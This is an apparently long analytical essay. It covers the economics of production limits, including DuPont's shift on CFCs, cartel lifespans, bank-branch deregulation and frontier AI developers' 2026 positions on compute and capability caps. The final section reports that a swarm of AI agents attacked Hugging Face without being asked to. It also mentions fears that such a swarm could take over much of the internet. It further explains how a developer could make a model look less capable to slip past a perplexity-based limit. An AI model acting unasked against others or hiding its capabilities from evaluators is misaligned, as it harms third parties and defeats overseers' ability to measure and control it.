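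The evidence against CFCs weakened in the early 1980s and then grew stronger. Around 1980, a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone, but later reports lowered the estimate to 2–4%. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Aircraft measurements in 1987 linked the hole to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review, found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter.

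### DuPont's change of position

In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it argued that the existing evidence was too weak. Johnson Wax, one of its customers, gave up CFC sprays that year without waiting for stronger evidence, and other consumer companies followed. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while the main European producers could still sell them for that use.

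*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of this. It also left them with so much excess capacity that they could not raise their prices. According to Smith (1998), DuPont's CFC business earned only 1.6% of sales after tax in 1974–79 and 3% in the early 1980s.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The Reagan administration had little interest in the proposal, and DuPont ended its research on substitutes.

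DuPont's scientists re-examined the risk to ozone in June 1986 because CFC production was growing again. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they modelled. In August the Alliance cautiously accepted a mild international limit, and in September DuPont publicly supported one. The company still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but it said that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth, so it was supporting something close to a freeze.

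The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, went much further and required a 50% cut. DuPont still opposed deeper cuts and rejected them in a letter to senators on 4 March 1988, according to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace. On 24 March, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company announced a complete phase-out.

Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont single-handedly broke the industry's united front in 1986. That description fits DuPont's relations with the European producers better than those with its American allies, because the Alliance had backed limits before DuPont did. DuPont broke more clearly with the Alliance in 1988, when it announced the phase-out alone and left customers worried about supplies for equipment worth billions of dollars.

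### New science and the threat of American rules

The simplest explanation for the 1988 decision is that DuPont kept its promise once the evidence was strong enough. DuPont made the announcement twenty days after the letter, too little time for the economics of CFCs to change much. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. But executives also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, and one of them argued that if DuPont hesitated, another producer would announce first and get the credit.

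The science less fully explains why chemical makers backed limits in 1986, when researchers still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's own modelling gave it a reason to limit growth, but it also had a political reason. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a DuPont environmental manager and the Alliance's director both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. After 1978, DuPont had good reason to fear a rule that applied to it but not to its European rivals.

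A firm in this position may support a limit that will cost it money. Without a limit, the three equal firms in the invented market earn 506.25 each. If an international rule holds each of them to 5 units, the price rises to 85 but each firm earns only 375. If a national rule instead holds two of them to 5 units and leaves the third free, the third firm makes 40 units, the price is 50, and the restricted firms earn 200 each, which is less than they earn under the international rule.

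If *p* is the chance that opposing the international rule will lead to the national one, a firm that opposes it can expect

506.25 − 306.25 × *p*.

This is less than 375 once *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A restricted firm that thinks the risk is higher than that should support the international limit, even though it would prefer no limit at all. Its switch to supporting the limit would then not be evidence that it secretly gains from the limit or that its conscience has changed.

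Fear of lawsuits may also have led DuPont to back limits, especially after its public promise, but the evidence for this is thin. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, attribute the company's support to profits, the ozone hole and the threat of American rules, and do not mention liability.

### Profit from substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported a limit mainly because it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. DuPont had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s, but they were too expensive to compete while customers could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create a market for them. The substitutes were forecast to cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and fewer companies would compete to sell them because they were hard to make. Customers could afford them because the refrigerant was a small part of the price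 of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

The potential gain was large. If a company sold 40% as much of a substitute as it had of CFCs, at five times the price, its revenue would double. If it also earned 10% on sales instead of 3%, its profit would be more than six times as high. These margins are illustrative, and the company would first have to pay for new factories.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disputes a more dramatic version of this story, in which DuPont already had a secret substitute that its rivals lacked. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that American producers protested loudly against the 50% cut throughout the negotiations, and that the important technical advances came only from 1988 onwards. He traces the story of the secret substitute to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's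 British rival. James Maxwell co-wrote a paper that fits this description, but he and Briscoe wrote in a 1997 article that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes before 1986.

Patents provide a good test of whether DuPont or other companies were hiding finished CFC substitutes. Chemists can often work out how a rival's product is made, so companies usually patent new chemicals. Any company with a hidden substitute should have rushed to patent it once the treaty created a market. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, searched American patents for 14 possible substitutes. She found few patents before 1987 and a gradual rise afterwards, with no sudden jump. An earlier draft, *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (Dugoua, 2018), found no jump in DuPont's own patents either.

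Dugoua also compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. She estimates that the treaty increased patents on the substitutes by about 135% with one method and 400% with another. The agreement therefore seems to have caused much of the innovation that people later used to explain why the agreement had been easy.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied to Parson that in 1980 DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, a leading substitute (Only In It for the Gold's *Lost in Ozone Again*, 2011). The patent shows that the work had begun early, but patents are public, so it is poor evidence of a secret. DuPont's lead was also short. In 1989 it expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, several months before ICI.

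The patent evidence cannot rule out the weaker claim that DuPont expected to beat its rivals in developing substitutes, even though it had barely begun. It had large research budgets and a strong position in every major market. By Falkner's figures, it spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company.

Expected profit does not explain the timing by itself. In 1980, CFC margins were already poor and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it fought the EPA's proposal. By 1986, the ozone evidence was stronger and regulation was more likely. Profit probably made it easier for DuPont to back limits, and it explains more of what the company did later. In 1991, after investing heavily in substitutes, DuPont encouraged the EPA to bring the deadline forward. By 1993, it had spent more than $500 million on substitutes.

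### Bootleggers and Baptists

When DuPont came to back limits on CFCs, it joined environmentalists who had wanted them for years. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

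Moral campaigners give politicians a reason for limits that they can defend in public, while the firms that back limits have money, expertise and a strong incentive to keep lobbying. DuPont could also tell governments, with more authority than environmental groups had, that substitutes for CFCs were possible.

The theory can explain why a rule passes, but not whether the rule is justified. In the invented market, cutting total output from 67.5 units to 45 costs buyers about 759 more than the firms gain. If each unit also harms people who neither make nor buy it, the cut prevents the harm from 22.5 units, so it is worthwhile if that harm exceeds 33.75 a unit. The firms gain the same amount however large the harm is, so we can't infer from their gain whether the cut is worthwhile.

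Smith cites an EPA estimate that ending CFC production would bring benefits of about $6.5 trillion. Even if that figure is many times too high, the benefits would still far exceed DuPont's CFC sales of $600 million a year. Similarly, an AI safety proposal accused of serving the people who wrote it could still benefit the public far more than it benefits them.

A firm's interest is still a good reason to examine the details of a rule. The 1987 treaty did not limit HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. Chemical makers rushed to expand production of one HCFC, even though scientists warned in 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable. DuPont later told Congress that it needed HCFCs for the transition and hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with them. Congress restricted them anyway in 1990. DuPont had a fair argument, since a shortage of substitutes might have kept customers using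 CFCs for longer, but its plans to sell HCFCs gave it a reason to overstate the need.

### Production allowances and trade measures

The Montreal Protocol froze each country's output and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then lowered the limit to 80% of those levels in 1993 and 50% in 1998. The EPA gave American producers free allowances in proportion to their own 1986 output, another case of grandfathering. A company that had made 100 tonnes of a CFC in 1986 could make 100 tonnes in 1990, 80 in 1994 and 50 in 1999. A newcomer had to buy allowances from an existing holder.

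Governments soon tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed in London to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and President George Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. Unlike the Texas oil quotas, which the state had adjusted to match demand, the CFC limits fell towards zero regardless of demand. A producer could therefore collect quota rent for only a few years and needed a substitute for CFCs to stay in the business.

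The treaty also addressed the problem that foreign oil had caused for Texas. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. They also threatened to ban goods made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them. A country that stayed out might keep making refrigerators with CFCs but could lose its customers in member countries, and it had more customers to lose as more countries joined. According to research cited by Dugoua, these measures encouraged almost every country to join.

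Trade restrictions alone did not satisfy developing countries, which used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs and had not caused most of the damage. In London, industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to help them, but rejected rules that would have forced DuPont and other companies to license their technology.

### Taxing away the windfall

Free allowances could have given CFC producers large windfall profits as supplies fell. Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals in its 1989 budget law, partly to raise revenue and partly to capture this windfall. The tax took effect in January 1990, at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs. (Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the tax to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.)

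A tax can take quota rent without raising the price further. In the invented market with quotas of 15 units, a tax of 11.25 a unit takes each firm's entire quota rent of 168.75. The price stays at 55 because the firms still want to sell at least their full quotas. If the tax rose above 30 a unit, each firm would choose to make fewer than 15 units, and the price would rise.

It is unclear how much extra profit the limits created for the tax to capture. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* says DuPont's executives realised that limits would raise CFC prices and the company's profits. But Smith reports that DuPont at first chose not to raise prices as supply tightened, because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes. In the mid-1990s DuPont said it had made less than its allowance for four years in a row. By then, the tax and customers' switch to other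 methods were probably doing more than the allowances to reduce output.

DuPont had helped to create a market for CFC replacements, but some of those customers never bought its substitutes. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. This undercut what had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

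### The phase-down of HFCs

Many refrigerators and car air conditioners came to use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer in the way CFCs do, but are powerful greenhouse gases. About twenty years after the Montreal Protocol, DuPont began to support phasing out HFCs too, and it again had a replacement to sell. C2ES's *Ten Myths About IPRs and the Montreal Protocol* (2016) notes that DuPont held patents related to a newer refrigerant, HFO-1234yf, and that many patents on HFC substitutes would expire in the 2020s. The patent owners therefore had a reason to want the change soon.

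The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires an 85% cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The limit fell to 60% of the baseline in 2024 and is due to fall to 30% in 2029. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, by then renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, supported the act. The EPA again distributes free allowances largely on the basis of past activity.

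In September 2025 the EPA proposed to relax its rules on which new equipment may use HFCs, but left the Act's schedule of cuts in place. If more new equipment uses HFCs while the supply keeps shrinking, HFC prices are likely to rise. That would benefit companies with allowances, at the expense of equipment makers that had already paid to switch.

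## What ended the restrictions

Japan planned to restrain its car exports for three years but did so for thirteen. New York's limit on taxi medallions had no end date and is still in force, but medallions have lost most of their value. A few famous cases like these can't show how long limits usually last or what usually ends them. Broader evidence comes from the hundreds of private cartels economists have studied, and from American laws against bank branches, which states repealed at different times.

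### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared many earlier studies and found that the average cartel lasted about five years, though the average ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples. In most samples, roughly half of the cartels broke up within five years, but between 12% and 37% lasted ten years or more. Among international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year and about twice as many lasted four to six. Makers of aluminium phosphide, for example, fixed prices from January to November 1990 and gave up because one major producer would not cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

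Detailed histories of nineteen industries give a higher average of 14 years, but the median is only six, because a few very long-lived cartels raise the average. Historians also tend to pick industries with a long or eventful record of collusion.

It is often unclear when a cartel ended. Some formally continue after they stop affecting prices. Others break up and form again, as copper producers did with cartels that began in 1888 (lasting 2 years), 1918 (4 years), 1926 (6 years), 1935 (4 years) and 1968 (19 years). A researcher who treats a price war as a punishment within a continuing cartel will count fewer and longer cartels than one who treats it as the cartel's end.

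The lowest average, 3.7 years, makes cartels look more fragile than they were. It comes from Suslow's own study of international cartels between the world wars, and it leaves out those that the Second World War interrupted. All 71 cartels in the study averaged 8.3 years. The lower figure covers only 28 of them, so the other 43 must have averaged about 11 years, and some might have lasted longer without the war.

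Later work gives similar or slightly higher figures. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, reports an average of eight years for a later Levenstein and Suslow sample. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* describes five to eight years as a rule of thumb that has changed little in a century, but warns that some of the data behind it are old.

### The cartels nobody caught

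Many of these samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, and nobody knows how well they represent the rest. Suppose half of all cartels would last two years if left alone and half would last ten, and the authorities have a 10% chance each year of catching any cartel still running. They would catch 19% of the short-lived cartels and 65% of the long-lived ones, so more than three-quarters of the cartels they caught would be long-lived. But the authorities would also have ended many of the long-lived cartels early, and badly run cartels may be easier to catch. The average lifespan in these samples could therefore be too high or too low.

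Legal cartels had less reason to hide, so they provide a partial check on the figures for prosecuted cartels. American export associations, which were exempt from antitrust law, had a median life of 5.3 years, close to those figures. Legal Japanese export cartels, which their government actively supported, lasted ten years on average.

Levenstein and Suslow excluded state-run cartels such as OPEC, because governments have aims besides profit and can enforce quotas in ways that private firms can't. The five-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long one would expect the Texas oil quotas, the limit on taxi medallions, or a government-enforced cap on compute growth to last.

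### Why cartels broke up

Stigler thought secret price cuts were the main threat to a cartel. Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow, whose studies are among those in the 2006 survey, each classified what ended the international cartels in their samples.

| Cause | Eckbo, 23 cartels | Griffin, 54 cartels | Suslow, 71 cartels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating or disagreement | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| Entry or substitutes | 26% | 33% | 16% |
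| War or other outside shock | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Prosecution | – | counted as a shock | 18% |

Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because he listed more than one cause for the end of some cartels. Suslow's sample has a large share of shocks because of the period it covers. In most of those cases, the shock was the Second World War.

These studies group cheating with open disagreement. The detailed industry histories separate them, and cheating then looks much less important. Cheating ended only three of fifty cartels. Entry by new firms ended just over a third, disputes over how to divide the market about a quarter, war 15%, and legal action slightly more than 10%. In the invented market with unequal firms, all three could gain from a limit but still had 10 units to bargain over. The histories suggest that this kind of bargaining does more damage to cartels than secret discounts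 do.

Cartels tend to last longer when their members have colluded before, probably because the members have learned how to run one. After about a decade of failed attempts, Swedish brewers formed a better-policed cartel in 1894, and then one in 1906 that lasted fifty years. But the longer a cartel lasts, the more time outsiders have to respond to its high prices. One study of American export cartels found that a cartel in its tenth year was 28–48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth.

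Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) examines 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. It separately estimates the risk that the authorities would end a cartel and the risk that it would collapse through defection, disputes or the entry of new competitors. The combined risk rose significantly after 1995, when the authorities began pursuing international cartels more aggressively.

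About a third of the 81 cartels had a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short of their quotas, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. The citric acid cartel, for instance, made a company that sold too much one year buy from a member that had sold too little the next. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This doesn't prove that retaliation caused the collapse, since a cartel that is already failing will have more cheats to punish. But the pattern fits the case of the Sugar Institute, whose members punished cheats only mildly.

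In theory, a firm that cares less about future profits should be quicker to cheat. The 81 cartels were less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy, but market interest rates made no difference. Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, covered more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. It found more break-ups when real interest rates were high, so the role of interest rates is unsettled.

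### Peltzman's test of the economic theory

Firms can keep a legal limit only as long as politicians leave it in place. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) asked whether the theory he and Stigler had developed could explain why American politicians had removed so many limits. If regulated firms had as much influence as the theory held, it is hard to explain why they lost those limits.

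Peltzman's main answer is that firms can compete away the profit a limit creates. In the invented market, quotas of 15 units raise each firm's profit from 506.25 to 675. Suppose the firms then compete through better service until each unit costs 21.25 to supply instead of 10. Their profit falls back to 506.25, but buyers still pay 55. If a politician removes the limit and the firms can drop the extra service, the firms lose nothing, while buyers gain about 1,266, minus whatever the service was worth to them. Changes in costs or demand can have a similar effect by bringing the regulated price close to the competitive one. In both cases, the firms have less to defend, and politicians lose less support by opposing them.

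The airlines fit this explanation fairly well, since they had spent much of their potential profit on flying half-empty planes. So do the railways, which were losing money under regulation. Trucking fits badly, because truckers and their union were still gaining a great deal from regulation when Congress opened the industry to competition.

Kroszner and Strahan, in *What Drives Deregulation?*, agree that the economic theory has explained the creation of limits better than their removal. The older view, that regulation serves the public, can explain why governments remove a wasteful rule but not why they introduced it.

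Peltzman's test also has an unavoidable weakness. Congress deregulated each industry only once, and several at around the same time. Inflation or a general change of opinion could therefore have caused the deregulation that appears to have resulted from shrinking profits in each industry.

### Fifty states and their banks

Limits on bank branches allow a better test because each state set its own. In the nineteenth century, states raised money by selling bank charters and taxing banks, so they gained from creating local monopolies. Many stopped banks from opening branches outside their home city or county, and some banned branches altogether. These rules protected small banks from larger, more efficient ones, and some survived for more than a century.

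Kroszner and Strahan studied the 39 states that still restricted bank branches in 1970. By 1992, 36 of them had allowed banks to expand across the state by buying other banks and turning them into branches. The study used 637 observations, one for each state in each year until it changed its law.

They estimated a hazard rate, the chance that a state deregulates in a given year if it has not already done so. If 20 states still have limits and 3 of them lift those limits this year, the hazard rate is 15%. In their model it equals

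*p* × *t*^(*p* − 1) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where *t* is the number of years since the start, *p* controls how the chance changes over time, each *x* is a characteristic of the state, such as the share of its bank assets held by small banks, and each *b* is the effect of that characteristic. The model also shows how much each characteristic lengthens or shortens the wait for deregulation, which averaged 15.8 years.

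Small banks had the largest effect on when states deregulated. Where their share of a state's bank assets was one standard deviation higher (about 5 percentage points), deregulation came 30% later, or about 4.7 years. Where their capital relative to that of large banks was one standard deviation higher, it came 2.4 years later. When the two economists estimated the effects of small and large banks' capital separately, higher capital at large banks sped up deregulation about as much as higher capital at small banks delayed it.

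Other industries also affected when states deregulated. In states where banks could sell insurance, a larger insurance industry delayed deregulation by about 3.5 years, presumably because insurers did not want to compete with banks that had large branch networks. The insurance results are less reliable than those for small banks, because they lose statistical significance once the model allows for regional differences. A larger share of small firms, which depend on banks for loans, brought deregulation forward by about three years. Having more Democrats in power delayed it by about two years.

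States where small, inefficient banks held more of the market deregulated later. If states had been trying to remove the most harmful restrictions first, these should have deregulated earlier. Public interest could still explain the result for small firms, since restrictions did more harm where many firms depended on local loans.

The same interests influenced Congress. In November 1991 the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to let banks open branches in other states. Representatives from states where small banks held a share one standard deviation above average were about 17% less likely to support it. The bill containing the amendment failed, but Congress passed a similar reform in 1994.

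The model explains why some states moved before others, but not why the change began in the 1970s after decades of stability. Kroszner and Strahan suggest that new technology had made local monopolies less valuable. The number of cash machines grew from 9,750 in 1978 to about 80,000 in 1990, and customers could also move their savings to money market funds by post or telephone. Computerised credit scoring reduced the advantage of knowing borrowers personally. Small banks therefore had less to protect, and large banks had more to gain from entering their markets. This is plausible, but the changes affected every state at once, so comparing states can't test it. Rising bank failures or a general turn against regulation could also have contributed.

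Many states initially let banks expand only by buying existing banks. This may have made reform easier for small banks to accept, because their owners could sell to larger banks and keep part of the value of their old local monopoly. New York's medallion owners received nothing comparable when ride-hailing apps arrived.

### The six historical subjects compared

A firm breaks ranks, as the term is used here, when it abandons the position held by most of its industry. General Motors and United did so by turning against a limit, and DuPont did so by coming to support one.

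| Subject | Enforcer | Basis of quotas | Duration | Incumbent that broke ranks | Main cause of decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private cartels | The members | Negotiated shares | About 5 years on average | Daimler, in the diesel case | Entry and disputes |
| Texas oil | Texas, backed by Congress | Wells and their depth | 1932–1972 | Small East Texas producers | Demand caught up |
| Japanese car exports | Japanese government | Past sales, loosely | 1981–1994 | General Motors | Factories in America |
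| US airlines | Federal board | Routes flown in 1938 | 1938–1978 | United | Wasted profits, then repeal |
| Taxi medallions | New York City | Cabs licensed in 1937 | 1937 to today | None clear | App cars |
| CFCs | Governments, by treaty | 1986 output | 1989–1995 in the US | DuPont | Planned phase-out |

Most of the limits that governments enforced lasted much longer than the average private cartel. Enforcement probably helped, but these are famous cases, and historians write less about short-lived limits. Some limits also mattered for less time than their dates suggest, since those on taxi medallions and Japanese cars probably had little effect at first.

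Several of the firms that broke with their industry did so because a limit restricted their own expansion. General Motors wanted to import more small cars, United wanted new routes, and small producers in East Texas could pump far more than their quotas. DuPont was an exception, because a limit on CFCs would help it sell other products.

### Three forms of decay

Some limits end suddenly while they are still restricting output, when a member leaves a cartel, a war cuts members off from each other, a court strikes down a rule, or a legislature repeals it. Output and prices can then change within months, as they did in East Texas when the courts blocked the early quotas.

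An attempt to relax a limit gradually can also end in its complete removal. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, Kahn (1986) recalls that he first meant to deregulate the airlines slowly, partly because they had been protected for forty years and needed time to adjust. Within months he concluded that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved.

Other limits gradually restrict output less, even though the rule remains in law. Sometimes demand or costs change until firms no longer want to produce more than their quotas allow. Texas kept its legal power to restrict oil after 1972 but had little use for it, and because prices were high, producers did not suffer. In other cases, supply from outside the quotas grows, as it did with Japanese factories in America and cars booked by app in New York, and quota owners can lose a lot of money.

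The invented market shows why incumbents may keep defending a limit that outsiders are weakening. Suppose three firms with unit costs of 10 keep to their quotas of 15, and outsiders begin selling 11.25 units. The price falls from 55 to 43.75, and each firm's profit falls from 675 to 506.25, the same as it earned before there was any limit or any outsider. The firms should still support the limit, because if the regulator abolished it and the outsiders went on selling the same amount, each firm would earn only about 388. They lose this reason only when outsiders sell 30 units, because each firm would then choose to make 15 units even without a limit.

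Unused quotas, such as Japan's from 1987, are a useful sign that a limit is losing force. Where owners can sell their quotas, a falling quota price is another sign, though it may only mean that buyers expect the limit to end.

Incumbents who are losing ground to outsiders often ask for another limit to support or replace the old one. Texas lobbied for controls on imported oil, and New York's taxi drivers campaigned for a cap on app cars. Similarly, regulation has sometimes replaced private cartels. American railways repeatedly failed to hold their cartels together in the late nineteenth century. Levenstein and Suslow note that scholars often cite these failures as a reason for the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator that could maintain the coordination that voluntary agreements had not.

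A new limit can also follow one that has worked, as when governments moved on from CFCs to the chemicals that replaced them.

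## What frontier AI developers have backed and opposed

No frontier developer has yet had to work under a compute growth cap. The evidence of how they would respond to one comes from what their leaders have written, which laws they have lobbied for and what they have given up voluntarily. What they have given up should count most, because a company gives up very little by publishing an essay.

### Who has endorsed a cap on compute growth

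OpenAI seems to be the only frontier developer that has publicly favoured a limit on compute growth. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models, but gives no rate or date. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published that May, raises the possibility of a collective limit on how much the capability of the leading models could grow each year, backed by a new international organisation.

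Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers limits based on capability to a cap on compute. In November 2026, according to the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggested no values. A plan he published in June does include a compute threshold, but it would decide which models had to undergo testing, according to a summary by ypyl (2026), *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*.

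Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, do not appear to have endorsed or rejected a cap on compute growth.

A growth cap allows the same increase whatever a developer has done about safety. Under a capability threshold, a developer that proved its safeguards adequate could continue at any speed, which gives it a reason to invest in them. But someone has to measure capability and judge what is adequate, and the developers know more about both than any regulator does. OpenAI's leaders propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

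(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit on capability they would want a model to look less capable than it is. This is fairly easy with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, because the final training that turns a model into a helpful assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. A regulator would therefore have to test the model before that stage. OpenAI's leaders would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which helps but also leaves more to dispute. A count of computing operations is a cruder measure but harder to disguise.

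### Anthropic's proposals and delays

Anthropic now asks government for much stricter regulation than it used to. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs. Most politicians had been unwilling to consider anything stronger. By then he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

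In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also asked the industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

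He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In his view, an extra year or two would now be far more useful.

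In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into five principles for a law, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The table, based on Diario TI's account, compares what he wants the law to require with what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports |
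| Testing and audits | By public agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block a model | Works with METR and with British and American government testers |
| Embedded evaluators | At every frontier developer | Gives some evaluators access similar to an employee's |
| Limit on self-improvement | Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors | Wait of 14 days |
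| Pacing | No model above a capability threshold without matching safety | Next model delayed by at least six weeks |

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the promise to give evaluators employee-like access but found that they had not received all of it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

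If a developer finishes a much more capable model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for about 8% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 33–49%. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's own rule is far weaker than the one he wants.

The delay is the largest of these sacrifices. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, are following.

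Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. At the recent rate, the compute used in frontier training runs grows by about 20% in six weeks. Investors also bear part of the cost. Anthropic went public eleven days before the announcement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

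There are still reasons to discount the sacrifice somewhat. Amodei describes the measures as experiments and has not made them permanent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. Part of the time goes to protecting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which a company would want to keep from thieves anyway. Anthropic has also continued to sell better products, releasing updates to its top models during the autumn.

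### OpenAI's pause and its proposed limits

OpenAI had acted first, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is harder to interpret than Anthropic's delay because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer. OpenAI may have had little choice but to stop and fix the problem.

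Altman and Brockman published their proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, developers would be tested on how well they can monitor their models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on an essay published eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had asked developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

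The two companies disagree most about who should impose the limits. Amodei wants a law, because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger everyone. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. A company can abandon such a standard more easily than it can ignore a law. OpenAI does not oppose legislation, and in September Altman had welcomed the idea of a federal safety framework.

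OpenAI has also published how its models' perplexity has improved over time, though the figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing them gives rivals useful information but also promotes OpenAI's preferred measure of capability. Amodei praised that measure as a step towards a common measure.

### Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and the employees' letter

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published his first essay, according to Scripps News. Neither man's company has since made a comparable sacrifice, at least in public.

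Google kept releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile post that should be read with some care, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On 29 November, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest gains in its Gemini models. This does not show that Google broke a promise, because Hassabis had agreed with a general aim, nobody had set a rate, and Google may have started training those models well before September.

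Meta has committed to less than the other four companies. In September all five signed the voluntary White House accord, which encourages developers to admit outside evaluators, but Meta was not part of the 12 September exchange between Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis.

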